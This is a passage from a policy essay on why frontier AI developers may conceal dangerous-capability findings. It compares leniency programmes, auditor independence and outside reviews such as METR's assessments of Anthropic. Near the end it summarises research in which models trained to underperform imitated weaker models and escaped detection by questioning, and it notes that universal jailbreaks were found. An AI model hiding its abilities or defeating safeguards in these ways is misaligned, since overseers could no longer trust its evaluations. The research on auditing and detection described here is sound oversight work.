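All these cases involve companies that admitted dangerous capabilities. Their costs will tend to be lower than average, because developers with more to lose from admitting stay silent. Suppose five developers have models above a threshold and each expects a false denial to cost $80 million. Admitting would cost them $50 million, $70 million, $100 million, $150 million and $200 million. Only the first two admit, at an average cost of $60 million, while the average for all five is $114 million. Someone who studied only the two admissions would conclude that developers can afford to be honest and that the proposals to reduce the cost of admitting are unnecessary.

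The sample is also small, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which has detailed thresholds, publishes a great deal and presents caution as part of its identity. A company with vaguer thresholds might never have to admit or deny anything. The absence of lawsuits after the 2025 findings is weak evidence about E, because no disaster has yet brought them before a court.

Developers that stay silent about crossing a capability threshold sometimes leave evidence. Anthropic, for example, has acknowledged that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a crossing, but it did not describe a case in which it acted on that reason. A more direct method would be to compare models that perform about equally on the same dangerous tasks and see which developers reported a crossing. Someone would have to test the silent developers' models with the safeguards off, and those developers have the least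 reason to allow it.

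## Whether protection for self-reporting brings out the truth in other industries

The AI cases come mostly from companies that spoke up, so they cannot show how a silent developer would respond to legal protection. Other industries have longer records. American pilots who report their own mistakes have had some protection since the 1970s. Cartel members and polluters who report themselves have had generous protection since the 1990s, and in 2015 Congress extended protection to companies that share evidence of cyberattacks. Commentators disagree about how far lessons from these industries apply to AI. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe some who would transfer other industries' controls with little change and others who would match each legal tool to one kind of harm.

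### Choosing not to know

In arguing for leniency, Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders already know what they have done. But an AI developer has to pay for tests to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities, and it can decide not to run them.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, analyse this choice for a seller that can test its product more easily than its customers can. If publishing the results is voluntary, customers treat silence as a bad sign, because a seller with good news would have shared it. A seller with a middling result then publishes too, so that customers don't mistake its product for the worst. In the end, sellers test their products, and all but those with the worst results publish them.

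If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they find, customers can infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing has not tested. They then have no reason to assume the worst, so the seller can skip testing and charge the price of an average product. Paradoxically, "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

The first half of this argument is weak for dangerous capabilities. Customers have little reason to avoid a model whose maker doesn't say whether it could help a terrorist, since the terrorist would probably harm somebody else. The second half applies better, because a duty to disclose dangerous capabilities still gives the company a reason not to look for them.

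Less testing does not always do harm. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that people spend too much on information when disclosure is voluntary, and that some of this information is only foreknowledge, which creates no value. In his model, requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. But a threshold test has social value, because the developer can add safeguards once it knows the result. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* also shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers are often in that position, since they have tested earlier models and can guess what the next one will do.

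An invented example shows how a disclosure duty could affect a developer, with amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose a thorough test costs 5 and has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. A clean result is worth 50 because it reassures business customers, so the chance of getting one is worth 35 on average (0.7 × 50). As in the original example, admitting a dangerous result costs 150, and falsely denying it costs 400 if the denial is exposed. Assume for now that a developer that never tests loses nothing.

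| Rule | What the developer would do with a dangerous result | Average gain from testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | Keep quiet, at no cost | 35 − 5 = 30 | Yes |
| Duty to disclose, 20% chance of exposure | Hide it, at an expected cost of 80 | 35 − 24 − 5 = 6 | Yes |
| Duty to disclose, 40% chance of exposure | Admit it, at a cost of 150 | 35 − 45 − 5 = −15 | No |
| Duty to disclose, 40% chance of exposure, cheaper admission | Admit it, at a cost of 90 | 35 − 27 − 5 = 3 | Yes |

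Doubling the chance of exposure made the developer honest in the original example, but here it makes the developer stop testing. If rivals have to install the same safeguards, the cost of an admission falls to 90, so the developer runs the test and the public learns the result. Any cost below 100 would have the same effect.

This is a problem for critics who would raise the penalty for false denials instead of making it less damaging for developers to admit dangerous capabilities. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds the same trade-off in a model of a firm that can research its product's quality. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also discourages the research.

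Lawmakers could instead penalize developers for not testing. If the penalty were more than 15, the developer would test even in the third case. Lawmakers could also require the tests, as Anthropic's June framework would, but a developer that fears the result can still run a test too weak to reveal a dangerous capability. Something similar happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance procedures continued.

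### When looking makes a company easier to catch

Testing can also produce evidence against the company that does it. In the early 1990s the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which would not otherwise have known about the emissions, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines.

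In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use this case to introduce a model in which a firm decides whether to investigate and then whether to fix what it finds. An investigation leaves behind documents and well-informed employees, so the regulator is more likely to discover the problem. Suppose a leak does harm valued at 30, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it has not. With a fine of 100, a firm that has investigated expects to pay 30, which equals the harm, but a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 15.

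They propose fining firms less if they investigated. Regulators usually cannot observe directly whether a firm did so, but they know how they caught it. In the paper's example, a revealing document turns up in 70% of cases against firms that investigated and 20% of cases against firms that did not. For a harm of 30, a fine of 40 with such a document and 240 without one makes both kinds of firm expect to pay 30. (The paper's text puts the lower fine at a third of the harm, but the arithmetic works only if it is one and a third times the harm.) They also propose an additional penalty for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it.

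Under the first remedy, an AI developer would get more lenient treatment if investigators found thorough test results in its files than if they found none. Pfaff and Sanchirico would grant this leniency whether or not the firm had disclosed the results. That is too generous when the main worry is concealment, so a separate penalty for lying would have to remain.

They also consider basing the discount on disclosure, which is closer to how most real programmes work. This works in their model because a firm that reports at all has to report the true harm. They warn that in practice a firm might disclose its lesser harms to reduce scrutiny from inspectors and keep quiet about the worst.

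### Polluters that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. EPA fines combine a part that recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule with a "gravity" part that punishes it. A firm pays none of the gravity part if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, normally corrects it within 60, and cooperates. It still has to give up its gain, and EPA gives only a loose assurance that it will not recommend criminal prosecution. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

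Nearly 3,500 facilities reported their own violations between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008). But most of what firms reported in the policy's first years was minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 self-reported violations with more than 16,000 that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those EPA found. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation, $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases, and more than $500,000 in the civil courts. The telephone company GTE alone reported 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to tell the authorities about batteries that contained sulfuric acid.

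The structure of the discount may explain this. Let F be the whole fine, x the share of it that is punishment, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation anyway. A firm that reports is excused the punishment and pays F × (1 − x), while a firm that stays silent expects to pay p × F. Reporting is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, however large the fine is. If the chance of detection is 20%, punishment has to make up more than 80% of the fine. It made up 98% of GTE's fine ($2.38 million, against a gain of $52,264), so reporting made sense if the chance of detection was above about 2%. A factory that had saved millions by not installing pollution controls would have had to give most of that money back if it reported.

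Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this properly, and they offer other explanations. Firms may have reported minor violations to distract inspectors. Firms that admitted illegal emissions also risked private lawsuits, which were less likely over late paperwork. And some firms may have audited themselves and fixed serious problems without reporting them, a success that would not appear in the records.

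For an AI developer, the costs of safeguards (S) and lost business (L) resemble the part of the fine that EPA does not waive. Legal protection and a lenient government could remove at most the costs of legal exposure (E) and government action (G), which are 50 of the 150 that an admission costs in the original example. The remaining 100 still exceeds the 80 that a denial costs.

Fear seems to have prompted more reports than leniency did. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reviews the research and concludes that companies mostly disclose violations when they are afraid of getting caught. *Turning Themselves In*, an earlier study by Toffel and Short, finds that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if officials had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer attention.

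Many states passed laws that gave further protection, including immunity and "audit privilege", which keeps a firm's own audit documents out of court. *Turning Themselves In* finds some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that audit privilege did. *Role of Environmental Self-Auditing and Audit Policies in Regulatory Compliance* likewise reports that the two kinds of law had opposite effects on facilities. Audit privilege is the nearest precedent for a narrow bar on using threshold findings as evidence, and it suggests that such a bar might not produce many admissions. The precedent is imperfect, because a privilege protects the whole audit and the proposed bar would protect only a conclusion that the developer had already published.

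Toffel and Short tested whether firms behave better after confessing. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, all in the same industries and with identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They then followed both groups for up to five years. Accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, relative to the others. The fall was 23% for facilities with clean records and 7% for those with recent violations, though the 7% could easily have been chance.

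Inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities 17% less often, though again only those with clean records benefited. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007), which covers hazardous waste instead of air pollution, also finds fewer inspections after a disclosure, but facilities with poor records benefited more. If confessing reduces inspections of firms with bad records, it is more plausible that some firms confess as a distraction.

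Matching cannot rule out that the managers who chose to disclose had already decided to clean up. The facilities also reported their own releases. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the policy went on to have much the same emissions trends as those that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction.

Pollution is in most ways better suited to self-reporting than AI is. The EPA programme covers thousands of sites, so the regulator can learn from many small reports even if a few large violations stay hidden. There are only about five frontier AI developers, and one hidden finding could matter more than everything they disclose. An inspector can also visit a site to check what was reported, whereas experts can study the same AI test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold. The EPA programme also excludes violations that may have seriously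 endangered the public, and a finding about biological weapons would roughly fit that description.

### The first cartel member to confess

Cartels are a better test of whether leniency can get companies to reveal a serious secret. Companies that agree to fix prices commit a crime, hide it and may make a lot of money from it. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing that the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started would escape criminal prosecution, along with its cooperating employees. A company could also qualify after an investigation had started. The other members faced heavy fines, and their executives faced prison.

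Only one company can be the first to confess, so each has to worry that another will confess before it does. Suppose a cartel member has a 20% chance of detection and would lose 400 if caught, so its expected loss from staying silent is 80. If there is also a 30% chance that a partner will confess, the expected loss rises to 176 (0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 80). The leniency programme therefore increases the expected loss from staying silent as well as reducing the loss from confessing.

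Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied how leniency affected cartels, using two decades of Justice Department cases. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so he relied on the timing of discoveries. Discoveries jumped soon after the leniency policy changed, as expected if leniency made cartels easier to detect. They later fell below their old level, as expected if it also deterred new cartels, leaving fewer to find. Using his model, he estimated that leniency raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by 59%.

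The percentages depend on the model, and there was no comparable group of American cartels without leniency. Penalties were also getting harsher in the 1990s, which could explain some of the deterrence. Still, this is the strongest evidence from any of the four fields that protection can bring out important information.

An AI developer that makes a false denial has no co-conspirator that could confess first, and its rivals do not have its test results. Its employees and outside evaluators do, and sometimes so do business partners such as Amazon, whose researcher found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A reward or legal protection for those people would resemble the cartel programme more closely than a safe harbor for the developer would.

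The evidence also differs between cartels and AI developers. A confessing cartel member can hand over emails, price lists and meeting dates, and the agreement is illegal whether or not it did much damage. A developer's files may show only that its staff disagreed about an ambiguous result. Authorities could punish a developer that plainly lied, but one that had merely chosen the more convenient interpretation would feel less of the fear that drives cartel members to confess.

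### Pilots and their mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about errors and near misses. It was set up after an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington in 1974. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same hill six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached everyone who needed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, so the reports go instead to the space agency NASA, which has no such powers and removes the names.

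The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. With a few exceptions, the FAA also may not use the reports themselves to punish anyone.

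NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, recently about 100,000 a year. It uses them to warn airlines and airports about confusing charts, runway layouts and procedures. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure what proportion of mistakes they report or how many accidents the reports have prevented. A 2004 government audit, quoted by Toffel and Short, found that the two agencies had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure the system's effectiveness.

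A pilot who reports straying from an assigned altitude risks mostly a penalty, and the programme removes that risk. Airlines do not lose passengers to rivals because one anonymous pilot misread a chart. Radar may also have recorded the error, which gives the pilot a reason to report it promptly and be protected if it is discovered. But the programme excludes the rare and serious events that most resemble a finding that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. NASA can also keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, while a report about a frontier model would identify its developer almost at once.

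The system would be easier to copy for smaller events inside AI companies. An engineer could report that a filter had stopped working for an afternoon, or that a flawed test had made a model look weaker than it was. An organization with no power to punish could collect such reports from all the developers and warn each of them about mistakes the others had made.

### Companies that share evidence of attacks

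The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to overcome companies' fear that sharing signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a piece of harmful code, would get them into legal trouble. It protected them from lawsuits over the sharing itself, from competition law and from public-records requests, and restricted how regulators could use the information against them. It did not excuse a company whose poor security had let the attackers in.

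The Department of Homeland Security built an automated exchange so that companies and agencies could send one another these signs within minutes. In 2020 the department's inspector general reported that few participants contributed any of their own and that much of the information lacked the context needed to act on it. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the volume shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. That drop is a poor measure of how companies responded to the legal protection, because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing. The law also covered sharing between private companies, which may have continued through industry groups and would not appear in the exchange's figures.

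The weak contributions from the start are more informative. A company could receive everyone else's warnings without sending any, and preparing useful ones took staff time. Legal protection changed neither fact. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, who have agreed to share warnings, face the same temptation to receive more than they send.

A malicious address is also much easier to share than a threshold finding, because the recipient can check it quickly and it reveals little about the sender's business. The government often cannot learn of an attack unless the company reports it, so companies had little fear of exposure to push them into sharing. If protection was not enough to produce a steady flow of facts that are easy to share and verify, it is unlikely to be enough for a disputed conclusion that is harder to share.

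### Where protection could help with AI

Leniency led companies to disclose serious secrets when they already feared that someone else would reveal them, and it led individuals to disclose minor ones when they had little to lose besides the penalty. A developer first admitting that its model has crossed a threshold is usually in neither position, because most of what it stands to lose is commercial and ambiguous results make exposure unlikely. None of the four programmes gives much reason to expect that legal protection alone would produce such an admission.

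A lower penalty for correcting an earlier false denial is more likely to work, especially if employees or an outside evaluator have seen the evidence. The developer then risks exposure if it stays silent, as a cartel member does. Officials would have to keep investigating after a confession, because a developer might admit to crossing a lower capability threshold to draw attention away from a higher one.

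Any such scheme would also need a rule about how thoroughly developers must test. Leniency works because companies fear being exposed, and without a testing rule, that fear could lead a developer to skip the most worrying test.

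## Whether outside assessors reach truer findings

Leniency for developers that correct a false denial works only if they fear that someone else will establish the truth. An outside assessor may fail to do so because it depends on the developer's goodwill or knows too little to contradict the developer. The best evidence on dependence comes from factories and garages. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn from inside an AI company.

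### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The factory normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They left about half under the ordinary system and moved the rest, at random, to a new one with four changes:

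- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, when repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly on the factories assigned to them than on those that had hired them. The false reports were therefore due more to the system than to the auditors' skill or character.

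Pollution also fell modestly at the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the factories with the highest readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so other factories had less to fear from an honest report.

If an auditor reports about one violation in eight (7 ÷ 59), then p, the chance of exposure in the cost inequality, is roughly 0.12. If the 80% reduction applied to particulates alone, the share of factories that auditors falsely passed would drop from 52% to about 10%, and p would rise to about 0.82. With a penalty of 400, the expected cost of denying would rise from about 48 to about 330, well above the 150 cost of admitting. AI evaluators are unlikely to achieve such a large change, because a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than a model's usefulness to a terrorist.

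### Why more inspectors can mean more leniency

Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet emissions limits. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps to explain the leniency. Because the state restricted what garages could charge, they had to compete on something other than price.

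The study was observational, so garages in crowded areas may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But the result fits what happened in Gujarat, and it should worry lawmakers who hope to improve AI evaluation by licensing many competing evaluators. A garage that fails one car loses a tiny part of its income, whereas an AI evaluator that divides its work equally among the five or so frontier developers would lose about a fifth of its business if one left.

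### What the AI proposals copy

Anthropic's June framework lists random assignment and a common industry fund only as options. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could neither choose their government evaluator nor withhold its fee. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

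An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access. Anthropic invited METR in, and without a legal duty to admit evaluators, it could invite someone else next time. Losing access would matter to an organisation whose reputation depends on having seen what others haven't. Assigning evaluators at random removes this pressure.

Repeat checks have received less attention than fees. Anthropic proposes that an agency rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning, but an evaluator can reason well from a bad measurement. A second team could rerun some of the tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the readings. Checking how evaluators interpret the results would be harder. One method would be to give them a few models with deliberately hidden abilities and see who finds them. Because the Gujarat researchers introduced their changes as a package, lawmakers can't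 assume that central payment would do much without repeat checks.

### When honest experts disagree

Even a fully independent assessor may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the lower biological threshold. The quick tests behind Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" mainly test knowledge, so researchers need laboratory trials to learn whether a beginner could do the physical work with the model's help.

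*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group that had just the internet. But the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

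One expert could read this as a failure to find any danger, while another could point out that the range includes the possibility that a model more than doubles a novice's chances. The trial was too small to settle the matter. If a model truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard statistical test with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference little more than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 people in each group. The participants also worked in the summer of 2025, and developers had released more capable models by the time the results appeared the following February.

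Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly" help someone with basic training, and more data would not settle what "significantly" means. Two experts who both accept a 1.4-fold improvement can disagree about whether it is significant, even if neither has a financial motive.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews are the most detailed public record of an outsider checking a frontier developer's findings. They covered research automation and misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions).

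Anthropic's February risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion in May and thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since, including results from METR's own tests.

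Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

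In both reviews, the outside assessors agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its stated reasons inadequate. A yes-or-no determination would have left out that criticism, because it would only have confirmed the conclusion.

### A factor of 1.97

The two reviews that METR published on November 5 concerned a much closer case. AI meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it doubles the pace of progress. Zinner recounts that in its public report in August, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

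Brinsa adds that METR calculated one leading indicator from the private report's figures and got 1.97. "Less than 2" was literally true, but a reader might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. Someone without access to the private report could not have made this correction.

It did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so a law that imposed duties at a value of 2 would have depended on a more precise measurement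 than anyone could make.

The evaluators had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training data on computing use, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it was checking how Anthropic interpreted its own measurements.

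Most of the team concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The table shows how much the benchmark estimate depends on the method.

| Method | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
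| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Choosing between them requires judging the benchmarks as well as Anthropic. News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

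The answer also depends on what the new pace is compared with. Anthropic's policy uses two baselines, the fastest pace before AI helped much and the pace expected now without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, hiring and other changes would have raised the pace to 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. Anthropic was therefore some way below the threshold if the new pace is compared with the pace expected without AI, but very close to it or past it if the new pace is compared only with the old one.

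Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the second view. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. From the published report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her post was about the situation in the autumn, so it does not directly contradict what most researchers thought about July.

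Cotra also checked whether METR's result was consistent with what Anthropic's staff said about their own work. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress might require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the amount of work researchers do has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she arrived at about ten times. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

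The agreement is encouraging, but staff voted in those polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. A consistency check like this can more easily expose an implausible claim than distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### How much the public can check

Anthropic had some control over what METR published in each of these reviews, but the terms changed.

| Review in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
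|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, plus a few of METR's own tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November, research acceleration | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

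In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues made some minor wording changes after comments from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. In November the company had narrower formal power, yet the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators with better access learn more of what a company does not want its competitors to read.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to a passage Brinsa quotes. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them. Mowshowitz accepted redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress ask to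 see the full version.

A second outside body could reduce this reliance on one organisation by reading the unredacted evidence and saying whether it agreed. But both evaluators would see much the same data from the same company. When METR carried out a similar review in 2025, it expected its methods to fail if a developer tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so in 2026, and a company intending to deceive is unlikely to have handed over figures that implied 1.97. Still, a finding that the developer helped to produce is weaker evidence when the developer is hiding something.

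The correction also came late. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would once have taken more than seven months. Five days after METR published, Anthropic determined, based on its expectations, that it had met the threshold.

Measurement may not catch up with AI capabilities soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even in publicly available models. An evaluator with employee-like access can avoid part of this problem by looking at how research is going inside the company, but only where the company grants access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier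 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. An evaluator that saw research data from all four could compare them, which it could not do with data from only one.

### Lessons from the UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models, has reached its clearest results on questions that one successful demonstration can settle, since a developer cannot plausibly dispute a demonstration that works. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

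Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder for an outsider than showing that it has one, because a better test might still reveal the ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the institute, studied an extreme case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some of a set of five models to perform worse than they could, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Questioning the underperforming models failed when they imitated a weaker model well. Further training, even on a single correct demonstration of the task, brought out their full ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

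An evaluator that can only send questions to a model could miss a deliberate deception, while one that can train the model has a much better chance of finding the hidden ability. In deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the ability matters more than why it was hidden. False alarms would matter more if the evaluator were accusing the developer of fraud.

The institute does not make binding threshold findings. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which the British government announced the body under its original name, said that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. That caution suits a body with limited time and access. If a law required such a body to make binding findings, it would have to decide the doubtful cases too.

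### Who should bear the doubt

In those cases, the result may depend less on who decides than on what the law requires when they can't tell. Suppose an evaluator must report one of three results: above the threshold, below it or unclear. If "unclear" counts as below, a developer with a dangerous model can avoid the full $150 million cost of a crossing by making the evidence ambiguous. It might run fewer trials, use an easier test or supply records that are hard to interpret. Even an independent evaluator could then honestly report "unclear".

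If an unclear result counts as above the threshold, a developer saves nothing by leaving the evidence unclear. A developer with a harmless model would gain $150 million by turning an unclear result into a clear one, so it would pay for a trial with 640 people instead of 153. Anthropic's earlier policy worked much like this when the company was unsure about Claude Opus 4.

But more testing cannot always give developers a clear answer. If no biology trial can finish before the next model appears, a rule that treats unclear cases as above the threshold would cover every capable model, and some harmless ones would keep the safeguards indefinitely. That may be acceptable at the lower biological threshold, where Anthropic found the cost reasonable. For automated research, the same rule could impose far more expensive security because of a disagreement over whether a figure of 1.97 should count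 as 2. A law could limit the cost by starting with duties that are useful even if the finding is wrong, such as logging AI development and giving evaluators continuous access, and requiring the most expensive measures only when the evidence becomes stronger.

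## Whether common rules can be enacted and reach every developer

A common rule, including one about who bears the burden of doubt, helps an honest developer only if its competitors have to follow it too. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind. Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI, the European Union has a law and a voluntary code on how to comply with it, and six American companies have made promises to the White House. None of these makes one developer's admission of a dangerous capability binding on the others.

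### State laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the main laws and bills up to June 2026. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December, ended up with the same test. Because the test depends on compute and revenue, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and assess its models' risks whatever it finds.

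Each developer writes its own framework, which determines what happens after a worrying finding. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company must install the safeguards it promised only if it admits that its model has crossed a threshold. An honest finding, which costs $150 million in the invented example, is therefore still more expensive than a denial, and California's fines are too small to change that. New York's law may be even weaker, because legislators removed its protection for whistleblowers.

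Illinois's 2026 Senate Bill 315 also imposes duties on a defined class of models, regardless of what their developers find, but it goes further by requiring an outside evaluator. The evaluator could raise p, the chance of exposure, but the state's fines would make up only a few million dollars of the example's $400 million penalty. The rest would have to come from lawsuits, cancelled contracts and the cost of hurried safeguards.

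States have passed disclosure rules close to what companies already do, but most stronger measures have failed to pass. Illinois is the exception. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, and California's did for part of 2025, but legislators removed the requirement from both. California now requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. No current state bill includes the power to order a full shutdown, which was among the most disputed parts of the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

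### The European code and its exceptions

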